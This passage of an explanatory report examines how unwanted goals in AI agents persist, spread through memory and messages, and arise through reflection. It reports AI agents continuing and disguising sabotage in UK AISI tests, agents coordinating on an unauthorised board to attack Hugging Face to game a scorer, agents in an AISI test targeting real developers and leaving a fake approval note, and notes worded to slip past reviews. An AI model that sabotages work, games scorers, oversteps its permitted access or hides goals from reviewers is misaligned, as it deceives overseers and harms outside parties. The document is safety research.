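Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with an agent that orders the queue in a hospital emergency room, using five seeds. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen showed notable drift. Recovery may have been easier because ordering the queue involves a simpler choice and fewer tools than managing the fund in the stock-trading task. Inherited drift therefore occurs in some tasks, but its size in a given workplace is hard to predict from the stock-trading results.

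### Partway through an act of sabotage

Buying the wrong stocks is a mild failure that the agent has no reason to hide. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied sabotage of AI safety research, an unwanted goal that is closer to scheming. In its tests, the model acts as a research agent inside an AI company.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute builds scenarios to test whether a model will sabotage research. Each scenario combines a purpose for the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves, with a method, such as writing training data. The researchers also vary whether the work would change the tested model itself and whether a user is present. A second model plays the user and invents the tool results. In this early round, the researchers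 found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice.

The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, but some of these refusals were short-lived. When the models worked without a user and tried to end a task they had not attempted, the software sent them a notice to continue. After two or three notices, the models sometimes reconsidered and did the work.

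UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) reports on an enlarged set of 297 scenarios and a new continuation test. For the continuation test, a separate model wrote transcripts in which an agent reasons about sabotage and begins to carry it out. The researchers cut these transcripts at various points, gave them to the tested model as its own history, and recorded whether it disclosed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

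| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Active continuation | Hidden from the user, among continued cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers continued cases whose history already contained reasoning about sabotage, and gives the share in which the model reasoned about sabotage privately but presented its work as benign. If that share held for all continued cases, Mythos Preview would have continued the sabotage and disguised it in about 4.5% of all runs, compared with about 0.2% to 0.3% for the two 4.6 models. The models therefore differ much more on this measure than on continuation rate alone. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

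These cases resemble scheming because they involve disguise, but they meet only part of the definition. The unwanted goal came from the transcript, and the reported figures don't show that the model had a plan beyond the task. The zero for Opus 4.7 is encouraging because it suggests that a capable model can read a history of sabotage as its own without continuing it.

By September 2026, researchers working with UK AISI were extending the method to other ways one agent can pass a goal to another, including summaries, memory files and shared code.

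### What the tests reveal about entry and exit rates

As in the example of models A and B, an unprompted test approximates the entry rate $p$ of an unwanted goal state, while a continuation test or a takeover reflects its exit rate $q$. In the Claude results, all four models look the same without prompting and differ only once they are in the unwanted state, so one kind of test can't replace the other.

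The number of scenarios limits what the tests can show about whether a model enters a goal state. If the 297 scenarios were independent samples of real use, finding no sabotage would make rates above about 1% unlikely but wouldn't rule out lower ones. But the scenarios aren't a random sample. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not being caught, or after some trigger that nobody tested. Redwood Research similarly argues that a model may consider ambitious strategies only when it is clearly working in the real world, with more computing power and freedom to act than a test provides.

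For persistence, the result depends on how much of the task remains. If a model must stay in the goal state for $n$ further turns to count as continuing, the continuation rate is

$$c = (1-q)^n.$$

A rate of 7% then gives an exit rate of 0.93, 0.23 or 0.05 when $n$ is 1, 10 or 50, and an average stay of about 1, 4 or 19 turns. The average stay could be even shorter if a single further act of sabotage is enough to count. The 7% is an average over many transcripts, so Mythos Preview might have a small chance of continuing the sabotage in each one, or it might almost always continue it in a few.

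That difference matters because the tested model did not produce the transcripts itself. When a model enters a goal state on its own, it does so in a context that makes the goal more likely, and that context may also help the goal persist. Suppose that a goal arises in only one context in a hundred and then lasts for the whole task, while in the other 99 the model would drop it immediately. A continuation test in randomly chosen contexts would measure 1% persistence, even though the goal would last every time it arose in real use. Continuation tests can therefore understate persistence. UK AISI suggests that models which continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested contexts, but considers the connection unclear.

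Artificial histories can also inflate the rate of continuation. A model that reads 20 pages about a saboteur may write the next page in character, as it would continue a crime story, even if it has no tendency to sabotage work elsewhere. Mythos Preview's hidden reasoning doesn't rule this out, because hiding the sabotage is part of playing a saboteur. As with the villain and the spreadsheet, one could test whether the model is playing a role or has the goal by giving it an unrelated task in the same context, with an opportunity for sabotage that the transcript never mentioned.

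Models may also notice that they didn't write the earlier turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) call the ability to distinguish altered from unaltered assistant turns "prefill awareness", and warn that models which act on it could undermine the validity of such tests. It isn't obvious which way this would skew the results. A model that treats the earlier turns as someone else's has less reason to be consistent with them and may correct them more readily than its own, but one that treats the whole scenario as fiction may go along with it.

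A separate problem is that models may recognize the whole scenario as a test. All the models in UK AISI's April report could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked, but this doesn't prove that they considered the question unprompted or that it changed their behavior. In the earlier round, the researchers scanned for unprompted remarks. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues had made the simulated software realistic enough that models could barely distinguish it from real use on ordinary coding tasks. Models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios because the work was unusually sensitive. Better software can't fix that, and the problem should shrink only if such sensitive work becomes ordinary for AI agents.

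Some of the artificiality is harmless, however, because companies do let one model continue another's work. In those handovers the model really does inherit a transcript, so the continuation rate measures the risk fairly directly, provided that the test transcripts resemble those that real agents produce.

### When resistance to drift is a problem

Less drift does not always make a model better, because an agent that never abandons a goal will also keep a bad one. Menon and colleagues make this point about their own measure. They argue that agents' difficulty in pursuing any goal steadily over a long context currently limits the harm from deception and manipulation. Agents that resist drift would lack this limit, and might also resist people's attempts to correct them.

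In the emergency room example, the agent's instructions put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones whatever their condition, and it came under pressure from news of deaths and complaints about waiting times. Most of the newer models that took over a queue ordered by medical need went back to ordering it by insurance. The study counts this as a recovery, which is correct for a test of obedience, though many people would prefer that the agent had kept ordering patients by need.

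A test that starts from the right goal can't distinguish a model that resists all change from one that reliably returns to its instructions. Suppose one model leaves its assigned goal for an unwanted one with probability 0.001 per turn and returns with the same probability. Another leaves with probability 0.01 but returns with probability 0.5.

| Chance of being in the unwanted state | Resists all change | Returns readily |
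|---|---|---|
| After 30 turns, starting from the assigned goal | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| After 30 turns, starting from the unwanted goal | 97% | 2.0% |
| In the long run | 50% | 2.0% |

An ordinary 30-turn drift test would find almost no difference between these models, but a test that starts them from the unwanted goal separates them immediately. In the stock-trading experiments, Qwen behaved more like the model that resists all change. It kept its goal under pressure, but it also kept pursuing a drifted goal it had inherited and following an outdated instruction. GPT-5.1 followed the current instructions regardless of what the history contained.

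Even GPT-5.1's behaviour protects people only from unwanted goals that enter through the history. If an attacker or a careless developer puts an unwanted goal in the instructions themselves, a model that always returns to its instructions will keep returning to that goal.

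## How a goal survives through memory and spreads between instances

An agent can take instructions from notes that earlier instances wrote, as well as from people. If an instance writes an unwanted goal into a notes file that the software loads at the start of every session, later instances may return to that goal as reliably as GPT-5.1 returned to its fund's mandate. The goal persists after the context in which it arose is gone, and it can reach instances that never saw its original cause. This requires several ordinary steps, such as saving the goal and loading the file, and any of them can fail.

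### From one context to the next

When a booking agent turns people away from the fourth-floor room on Tuesday, its goal carries over to Wednesday only if the agent writes something that outlasts the session. It may have no reason to do so, or it may record an action, such as "moved Thursday's meeting to the second floor", without the aim behind it.

The software then has to keep the text. A clean-up routine may delete the note as out of date, or merge it with others into "some staff complain about noise". On Wednesday the software must also load the note into a new context. It usually loads a short notes file whole, but from a large store it retrieves only the entries that look related to the task, so an instance answering a question about parking won't receive a note about the fourth floor.

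A note that reaches the new context may still seem irrelevant to the instance that reads it. The instance may read "keep the fourth-floor room free" as a request that expired with Tuesday's meetings, or as a record of what some earlier instance did. A record probably has less effect than an instruction, just as harmful examples in a prompt had less effect when the prompt presented them as evidence to consult. An instance that does read the line as an instruction may reject it because the firm has instructed it to book any free room, and may also report the note to a person.

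An instance can also further a goal without adopting it. For example, Wednesday's instance believes a note saying that the room is out of service and copies it into its own notes. Someone who counts only refusals would mistake the spread of this belief for the spread of the goal.

### What can carry a goal

Agents leave text in many places besides a notes file, and these places differ in who reads the text and how the reader is likely to interpret it.

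| Channel | Usual readers | Most likely point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction summary | The next context of the same task | The summary leaves out the goal |
| Memory file or database | Later sessions for the same user or firm | The software doesn't retrieve the entry |
| Shared code and documents | Any agent working on the project | The reader sees a description, not an aim |
| Messages | Agents running at the same time | The recipient refuses |
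| Public web pages | Agents of any company | Few agents find the page or trust it |
| Weight updates | Every instance of the new version | Training doesn't reinforce the goal |

Only one instance reads a compaction summary, but it treats the summary as an account of its own work and continues from there. More sessions read memory files, though usually as background information. In shared code, an instance could split a goal, such as weakening a monitoring program, across several to-do comments that each look harmless. Another agent might then complete every item without holding the goal or noticing it. Unlike stored notes, messages let the sender answer objections and apply pressure.

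Weight updates are the most speculative channel, and a model that receives them is no longer frozen. Redwood Research considers a scenario in which a developer retrains its model every few days on recent conversations and code, so that the model can recall them without needing them in context. Anything that instances wrote could then end up in the weights. A goal would spread less easily through training that rewards good work on tasks, because people decide what to reward. An instance would have to behave in a way that led the training to reinforce its goal, perhaps in coordination with other instances.

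### The copying number

A session is one instance's work from an empty context until the software discards that context. The copying number $R$ summarizes the whole chain. It is the mean number of later sessions that adopt a goal because of one session that held it.

Suppose that a goal arises afresh in one session. On average that session causes $R$ others, those cause $R^2$ more, and so on. If $R$ is below 1, the total is

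$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

That makes 2 sessions at $R = 0.5$ and 10 at $R = 0.9$. A goal can therefore be ten times as common in real use as in tests without spreading out of control. If the goal is present in one in 10,000 test sessions that start with an empty memory, and $R$ is 0.9 in real use, it will be present in about one in 1,000 real sessions.

When $R$ is above 1, the number of new sessions grows each round until few sessions remain to convert, the task ends, or somebody deletes the notes. At $R = 1.5$, the tenth round has about 58 times as many as the start. But if the number of sessions that each holder converts follows a Poisson distribution, about 42% of fresh entries still die out on their own at this $R$.

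The steps of transmission show what $R$ depends on. If they are independent of each other,

$$R = w \cdot k \cdot m \cdot r \cdot a,$$

where $w$ is the chance that a session holding the goal writes it down, $k$ the chance that the software keeps the text, $m$ the number of later sessions that load it, and $r$ the chance that such a session treats it as relevant. The last factor, $a$, is the increase in the chance of adopting the goal compared with a similar session that never saw the text.

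Suppose the booking agent writes its aim down one time in five, and half of those notes survive the clean-up. Each surviving note is loaded into 30 later sessions, half of which find it relevant, and reading it raises their chance of adopting the aim by 0.4. Then $R$ is 0.6, and each fresh entry of the goal leads on average to 2.5 affected sessions, counting the first. If the firm loads the same file into 60 sessions instead of 30, $R$ rises to 1.2 and the goal can keep spreading, even though the weights and the note are unchanged.

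Only the adoption step has anything close to measurements. Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage in 7% of the transcripts that UK AISI gave it as its own history. If a stored note led to adoption at the same rate, it would have to reach about 15 sessions per holder for $R$ to exceed 1. A note probably influences the model less than a transcript it takes for its own past, so the true number may be higher.

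Because $R$ is an average, it also doesn't show how the goal is copied. One instance might write a line into a file that 1,000 sessions read, and 100 of them might adopt the goal without writing anything further. Deleting that file then stops the spread. But if each of those 100 sessions writes its own copy somewhere else, deleting the original does little to stop it. The number of affected sessions could be the same in both cases, so an investigator has to trace which session read what.

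### Why long-term goals may have an advantage

In 2025 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued that some goals are much more likely than others to get through this chain. An instance with a goal for the distant future has a reason to write the goal down, protect the note and word it persuasively, because every later instance that shares the goal makes success more likely. An instance that only wants to finish today's report gains nothing by influencing later instances. Mallen was building on the researcher Seth Herd's argument that agents with long-term memory might change what they value as they learn.

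Mallen gives the example of an AI that in some contexts dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Most of the time it makes only a trivial change for their benefit. Occasionally it leaves a prominent note, in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. It does this secretly because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over many rounds, such notes could turn a rare, weak aim into a common one strong enough to motivate taking power over the company. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

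The argument applies only to deliberate transmission. An instance may also pass on a goal without meaning to, for example by writing an honest summary of a task it had misunderstood. It may also store a belief that changes how later instances apply their values. For example, if an agent concludes that "people" includes some AI systems and records this, its successors may extend their care for humans to those systems. Text spreads unintentionally when it happens to be vivid, useful or often retrieved, and none of these properties favours long-term goals. Mallen expects companies to prevent much of this unintentional spread because it would produce noticeably bad work. Deliberate transmission worries him more, since the instances would be trying to get around the safeguards.

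He also doubts that tests before release could reveal the problem. An evaluator might build a memory store as large as the real one, but couldn't easily reproduce the long history of writing, rereading and pruning that determines which entries survive.

In 2025 Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". He knew of no clear example, and it was unclear what medium such goals would spread in. Redwood Research's later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, discusses models whose main goal is to score well in training and tests. Such goals rarely extend beyond the current task, so they give other instances little reason to resist if one instance adopts an ambitious long-term goal and starts recruiting them. The essay describes this as the most plausible direct route from a company's internal use of AI to a catastrophic loss of control, but considers all such routes implausible.

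It also describes how an ambitious instance could recruit other instances without changing their goals, by promising them a reward for their help. They would then work towards its goal for their own reasons, and would stop if they no longer found the promise credible.

Selection among text memories probably has weaker and more benign effects than selection in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, so it can change a model's tendencies directly. Selection among memories can only favour behaviour that text can bring out while the weights stay fixed. For a schemer to emerge this way, some text must be able to turn this particular model into one, an instance must find that text, and the text must survive alongside many others. If training didn't produce a desire for power, the traits that prevented it will probably also make such texts hard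 to find. Existing faults, such as careless work and cheating on tests, would then probably spread first.

Long-term plans are also at a disadvantage because they go through fewer rounds of selection. A note that gets itself copied every day goes through about 180 rounds in six months, while a plan that takes six months to succeed goes through one. The motive Mallen describes could partly make up for this, since an instance that wants influence can copy the tactics of the short-term notes. Deployment also gives agents a reason to think ahead that training mostly lacks, because work on a real project remains after the session ends and later instances can continue or undo it.

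For current text memories, the objection seems stronger than the argument. The objection could stop being persuasive if developers adopt memories that people can't read, or if agents begin to learn during deployment by updating their weights.

### Grok and the personas that users pass on

The Redwood essay on fitness-seeking gives one example of an accidental trait that spread in this way. For a period in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The proposed mechanism is that one instance uses the name in a public reply, users quote the reply, and later instances read the quotation and adopt the name.

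But all of these instances shared one set of weights and probably the same instructions, and many were answering users who were trying to provoke them. Any of these could produce the same outburst in many places at once. Showing that the name spread would require comparing instances that had read earlier "MechaHitler" posts with instances that replied at the same time without having read any. Redwood Research gives no such comparison. Even if the name did spread, the example doesn't show that a goal did, because it doesn't show instances working towards an outcome.

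Users can carry a goal from one chat to another by copying text. Some ChatGPT users have described a persona, often called Nova, that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. ChatGPT's memory feature may have helped the persona return, but users can also carry it over by pasting its text into a new chat or posting the text for others to paste. These accounts come from people who chose to share a striking conversation, so we can't tell from them how often pasting the text failed or how often the persona appears without it.

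### The Hugging Face incident

Far better evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into target software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

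The agents had much in common before they communicated. About 95% of those involved in the attack were instances of a single unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received one of the estimated 30% to 40% of tasks in this test that couldn't be solved in the permitted way. They still pursued a passing score, so they looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

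Agents got a plan from the board, but not the wish to cheat, which the test and the weights had already produced in one agent after another. When an agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems on the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were participating. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand soon joined.

The agents' reasons also suggest that most of them saw the attack as a means to another goal. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period found an interest in the scorer in 97, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help the others in 21. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the test's target programs. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

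The experiments that agents ran on themselves show something closer to a new goal. To gather information for the others, some agents tried procedures likely to ruin their own chance of passing. Recruiters pressed them to volunteer, arguing that they had little to lose and that the result would help hundreds. One reluctant agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." When an agent gives up its own score, a goal of helping the board predicts its behavior much better than a goal of passing its own test.

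However, that aim may not have come from the board. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so the messages may only have prompted them to act on an existing tendency. Many of the volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their own attempt, so they had little to lose by sacrificing it.

A comparison with agents that never found the board would help separate these explanations, but METR's analysis covers only agents that used it. The speed of growth doesn't show which explanation is right either. Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six, but OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Dividing one day's total by the previous day's would mix recruitment with new arrivals and give a meaningless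 $R$.

An unplanned experiment showed that the agents' habit of communicating depended little on stored text. Agents had been using a message board in June. On 6 July, while dealing with a security problem, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the underlying software, which erased all the messages. The next set of agents started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some of them were communicating too. A few hours later another agent, unaware of them, set up the board that became the main one. The entry rate was so high that the practice could return even after the messages were erased. OpenAI has said that agents had used such boards during training since May, so training may have strengthened the habit.

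Other things did pass from agent to agent, and METR could trace some of them. The agent that founded the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer called it its "predecessor", accepted its findings without repeating the work, and then directed hundreds of other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

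The notes also repeated the agents' false belief that a checker would read their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the answer honestly. The agents spent days trying to defeat this checker, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

The clearest case of one agent copying another is harmless. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. More mailboxes appeared over the next few hours, and then one agent inspected a mailbox that was seven minutes old and decided to adopt "this new convention". Because METR could read that agent's reasoning, it could tell that the agent had copied the idea rather than reinvented it. No one has yet traced the spread of an unwanted goal as carefully.

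Agents did not always adopt the goal. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, although it continued to use stolen access. Such restraint was rare. The attack faded after 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all of the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The board still held their messages, but the few remaining agents didn't rebuild the campaign before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. A later group rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that it found in the posts there, after the agents that introduced the method had stopped running.

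### The UK institute's incident

Later in July the UK AI Security Institute discovered that agents in one of its security tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran two versions of the test 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Two occurred in one run with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

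One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent deliberately made its own login details public for this purpose. This was intentional transmission from one run to another through the open web, which would have been a speculative example in 2025.

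However, the agents again spread a means of reaching a goal rather than the goal itself. Every agent in these runs already had the task of solving the challenge, and AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. An agent that picks up another's account under these conditions may not have adopted any goal from it.

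Mistaken beliefs may have mattered more. In a diagram from the institute's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent chose the software project after a keyword search, apparently believing, wrongly, that the project was connected to the test. The agent also left a fake message for the next AI agent, claiming that its code had been approved and only needed to be merged. An agent that believed this could have completed the attack while thinking it was doing routine maintenance. The first agent judged that it was probably on the real internet but, according to iTnews, seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

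Drawing on the institute's incident report, researchers working with it suggest only as a possibility that compaction helped keep the agent on this course, with each summary carrying the agent's wrong assumptions into the next context. That would fit how compaction works, since summaries tend to state conclusions without the doubts that came with them.

A controlled study could answer the questions these incidents leave open. Researchers would have instances of a frozen model write to memory, some with an unwanted goal and matched ones without it. They would then give each memory store to fresh instances, set them identical tasks, and repeat the process for several rounds. The difference between the two lineages would give $R$ for that model, goal and memory system. The stock-trading takeover comes closest so far, but it passes on a complete history and covers only one handover. No published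 experiment seems to have followed an unwanted goal through several generations of stored notes.

### What correction leaves behind

A firm that finds unwanted notes will delete them, so a growing share of those that remain will be hard to spot. Suppose a memory store contains 1,000 unwanted notes, 900 of them easy to spot. Each review removes 90% of the easily spotted ones but only 10% of the rest.

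| Reviews completed | Easy to spot | Inconspicuous | Inconspicuous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 73 | 99% |

The reviews are worth doing because they remove over 90% of the notes. But the first review finds 820 notes and the third only about 16, so the firm could easily conclude that the store is nearly clean. The result can be worse if the notes also spread. Suppose both kinds would have an $R$ of 1.2 without reviews, and each review happens before anyone reads the new notes. Reviews then reduce $R$ to 0.12 for the conspicuous goals and 1.08 for the inconspicuous ones. The conspicuous goals die out, while the number of sessions holding the inconspicuous ones in each round grows nearly fivefold after 20 rounds.

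In a related argument about training, Redwood Research says that developers who repeatedly train against the misbehaviour they notice select for models that misbehave where nobody looks, including models patient enough to wait. The effect should be weaker with frozen weights, because deleting a note changes only which notes remain and doesn't teach the model to hide the next one. This would not hold if instances recorded which notes had disappeared and began to word new ones more carefully.

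A goal that spreads through notes is hard to hide from other copies of the same model, because a note clear enough for a later instance to understand is usually clear to them as well. A firm could therefore ask a fresh copy to search the memory for signs of a spreading goal. Redwood Research suggests this check but warns that the copy may not report a note if it comes to agree with it while reading. METR found a similar problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its write-up failed to make clear that an action had been plainly malicious and deceptive.

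Other measures can work even when nobody recognises a bad note. A firm can look for entries that instances consult unusually often, or that change how instances behave. It can split the memory into separate stores, so that each note reaches fewer sessions and $m$ falls. A copy of the model without access to the memory can watch the agent's actions, although it may lack the background to see what is wrong with them. Deleting the whole store at intervals removes both hidden and obvious notes, but it also removes everything useful the agents had learned and doesn't change how often the goal arises afresh.

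## What happens to goals when a model reflects on them

An agent can also arrive at a new goal through reflection, which here means reasoning about its own aims, even when no prompt or note contains that goal. The agent puts its aims into words, compares them with each other or with its recent actions, and finds a conflict or a gap. It may then restate, rank, drop or extend those aims.

Reflection is reasoning about goals, whereas most of an agent's reasoning is about means, such as which tool to call next. Reflection also differs from the drift that occurs in long conversations, including those about the model's own nature, because drift needs no argument, while reflection produces a reason the agent can return to later. In a model with frozen weights, though, that reason is only a few more sentences in the context.

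Suppose a colleague asks the booking agent on Tuesday afternoon why the fourth-floor room is always out of service. The agent looks for a justification in its instructions and finds none. It may conclude that it has been inventing excuses and stop, in which case reflection has ended a passing goal. Or it may decide that staff need quiet to work and that an empty room helps them. The goal's justification then no longer depends on the bitter mail thread, so its exit rate probably falls. The agent may even reason that the room is only one source of noise and start moving loud teams to other floors, although no email or instruction asked for a quieter building.

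### Why an agent might question its main goal

An agent that gets stuck on one part of a long task has to be able to ask whether that part is still worth doing. Lucassen (2024), in *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment*, calls this ability "stepping back". He observes that most alignment work doesn't try to make a model's values stable under reflection. He considers this approach sensible but warns that the ability to step back could undermine it.

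Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, considers an agent that keeps asking why it is pursuing each goal. He imagines a helpful and honest agent collecting reviews to evaluate a product. After separating real reviews from fake ones, it asks why it did that and answers that the evaluation required it. It then asks why it is doing the evaluation and answers that a user requested it. The agent will usually hand over the result at this point, but it could also ask why it does what users request, and it would find no clear answer. Herd doubts that an agent that asks why it pursues every subgoal will always stop at the user's request.

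An agent whose main goal is to fetch coffee has an obvious reason to keep that goal, since switching to another won't get the coffee fetched. Herd accepts this, but points out that an agent can also fail because it has misunderstood its goal, and that goals stored as tendencies in a network's weights are bound to be imprecise. Clarifying them is therefore useful, but it can also change them. If an agent concludes that its real aim was different from what it had thought, and the new description predicts different actions, it has a new goal by the behavioural definition.

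The conclusions are hard to predict because reflection can bring in situations that training never covered. Someone deciding whether to give a stranger five dollars may wonder what to do the next hundred times. An agent that asks how its values would apply if it ran the world is extrapolating much further. Some of the conclusions Herd lists are harmless, such as that the agent's goal is simply to follow instructions. Others are that harmlessness means forcing people to be safe, or that the agent can supply its own goals without humans. An agent might also keep its current task as its goal, such as writing a research report, because changing goals would leave the report unfinished.

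Herd then asks whether the intended goal is more likely than all the alternatives put together, and suspects that it isn't. This step is weak because anyone can lengthen the list by thinking of another alternative, and nobody knows how probable each one is. Herd calls his count very inexact. The list is still a useful reminder that a model's good behaviour so far is compatible with many different goals.

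Reflection might also make a goal much harder to change. Two open-ended goals compete for an agent's time, and an agent that notices this has a reason to rank them and to prevent its later self from reversing the ranking. The exit rate would then drop sharply for whichever goal ranked highest at the time, a change Herd compares to a liquid turning solid. He once hoped this process would preserve the goals developers had chosen. He now expects an agent to examine which goals matter before locking them in, so the process might preserve a reinterpretation of the developers' goals instead.

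One reader asked Herd whether this could happen without a deliberate decision, if an agent came across an aim that felt right and kept to it. The reader suggested giving a model slightly contradictory goals and seeing whether it settles on one over a very long context.

### From several values to one

Reflection may lead a model to replace many specific goals with a few general ones. Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes an agent that starts treating its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Ngo's clearest example in ethics is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare.

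According to Ngo, systematization trades simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving existing values and goals. He gives no formula, but a toy version might be

$$\text{cost} = (\text{number of rules}) + \kappa \times (\text{number of past judgements reversed}),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how conservative the agent is. Suppose an agent has six rules, and a single principle would reproduce all but three of the judgements it has made with them. Keeping the rules costs 6. Adopting the principle costs $1 + 3\kappa$, which is 4 if $\kappa$ is 1 and 7 if $\kappa$ is 2. The less conservative agent adopts the principle and the more conservative one keeps its rules. But the formula counts only judgements the agent has already made. A principle might reproduce every one of them and still recommend something terrible in the next unfamiliar case.

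Ngo expects that early AI systems will have a mix of wanted and unwanted values, and will behave acceptably because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of them. Systematization could remove this protection. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to see both as ways of gaining influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might settle on doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which could be an improvement.

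A model could pass its tests without any deception and adopt an unwanted aim only later, when a new situation prompts it to reconsider its values. Ngo compares an AI to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. Closer questioning during the campaign wouldn't have revealed a hidden plan, because the politician didn't have one yet.

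Ngo is mostly writing about training, during which weight changes could gradually simplify a network's values. A frozen model can do this only explicitly, by reasoning about which principle would best cover its values and writing down the answer. Ngo also describes an opposing process, value concretization. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources might come to value only money if further training offered it no other resource. This also relies on training, although a frozen agent could still write itself narrower rules.

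It isn't clear how strongly AI systems would tend to systematize their values. Ngo points out that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and thinks AIs may be more conservative than people because large networks have less need to save capacity. One reply to Ngo's essay suggests that the urge to systematize values is partly a cultural habit educated people picked up from science. If so, language models may have learned it from those people's writing. But people can resolve conflicts between moral rules without a general principle, and they usually just follow one of the rules or add an exception for the case at hand.

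### A rule about candour, with and without memory

Suppose the firm's agent also helps staff with documents. It values both candour and helpfulness, and its instructions don't rank them. An employee asks it to tidy up her slides, which are due in ten minutes, and the agent notices that a sales figure is wrong. Raising it could make her late, but staying silent would not be fully candid. The agent considers why candour matters and decides it is because people need the truth to get what they want. It derives the general rule that candour is one way of being helpful, so it should tell people whatever will help them. It then corrects the figure and tells her so in one line, which nobody would object to.

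A week later, another employee asks the agent whether his proposal has a chance. The agent knows from the manager's mail that it doesn't. But the employee needs a finished draft for his annual review and will probably give up if he hears this. If the agent still valued candour separately, it would at least avoid reassuring him. Under the rule, it can lie to him because the lie helps. The rule has turned candour into a means to helpfulness, although this wasn't visible in the case of the slides.

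If the agent has no memory between sessions, the rule disappears when the first session ends. The second employee gets a new instance that holds both values separately and has to resolve the conflict again, perhaps by making an exception that covers only his case. If the agent saved the rule, the new instance reads it without knowing about the slides or the deadline that led to it.

Suppose one session in 500 arrives at this rule by itself and, if there is a notes file, saves the rule there for all later sessions to load. Suppose also that 40% of the sessions that load the rule act on it, and that some sessions notice the problem and delete the rule. The notes file then follows the same two-state chain as before, with the rule either present or absent.

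| Arrangement | Sessions per 1,000 that act on the rule, in the long run |
|---|---|
| No memory | 2 |
| Memory, and no session ever deletes the rule | about 400 |
| Memory, and one session in 100 that load the rule deletes it | about 70 |
| Memory, and one session in 10 that load the rule deletes it | about 10 |

The agent reaches the rule on its own equally rarely in all four cases. When the agent has memory, the outcome depends mostly on how often it critically examines the rule in later sessions, which is also a form of reflection.

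In recent work on agents that keep learning after release, reflective goal-formation is the process in which an agent reasons about its objectives, revises them and keeps the result. It could be one step in a longer sequence, in which an agent picks up unwanted tendencies from its work, forms them into a coherent long-term goal through reflection, then passes that goal on through shared memory. The danger is greatest if what the agent learns is stored in its weights, where people can't easily read or remove it. If a revised objective is kept as readable text, people can find and delete it, but they would still have to recognise it as a problem. That could be hard with a rule such as "candour should help people", which sounds like good advice.

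### Why reflection may be harmless or corrective

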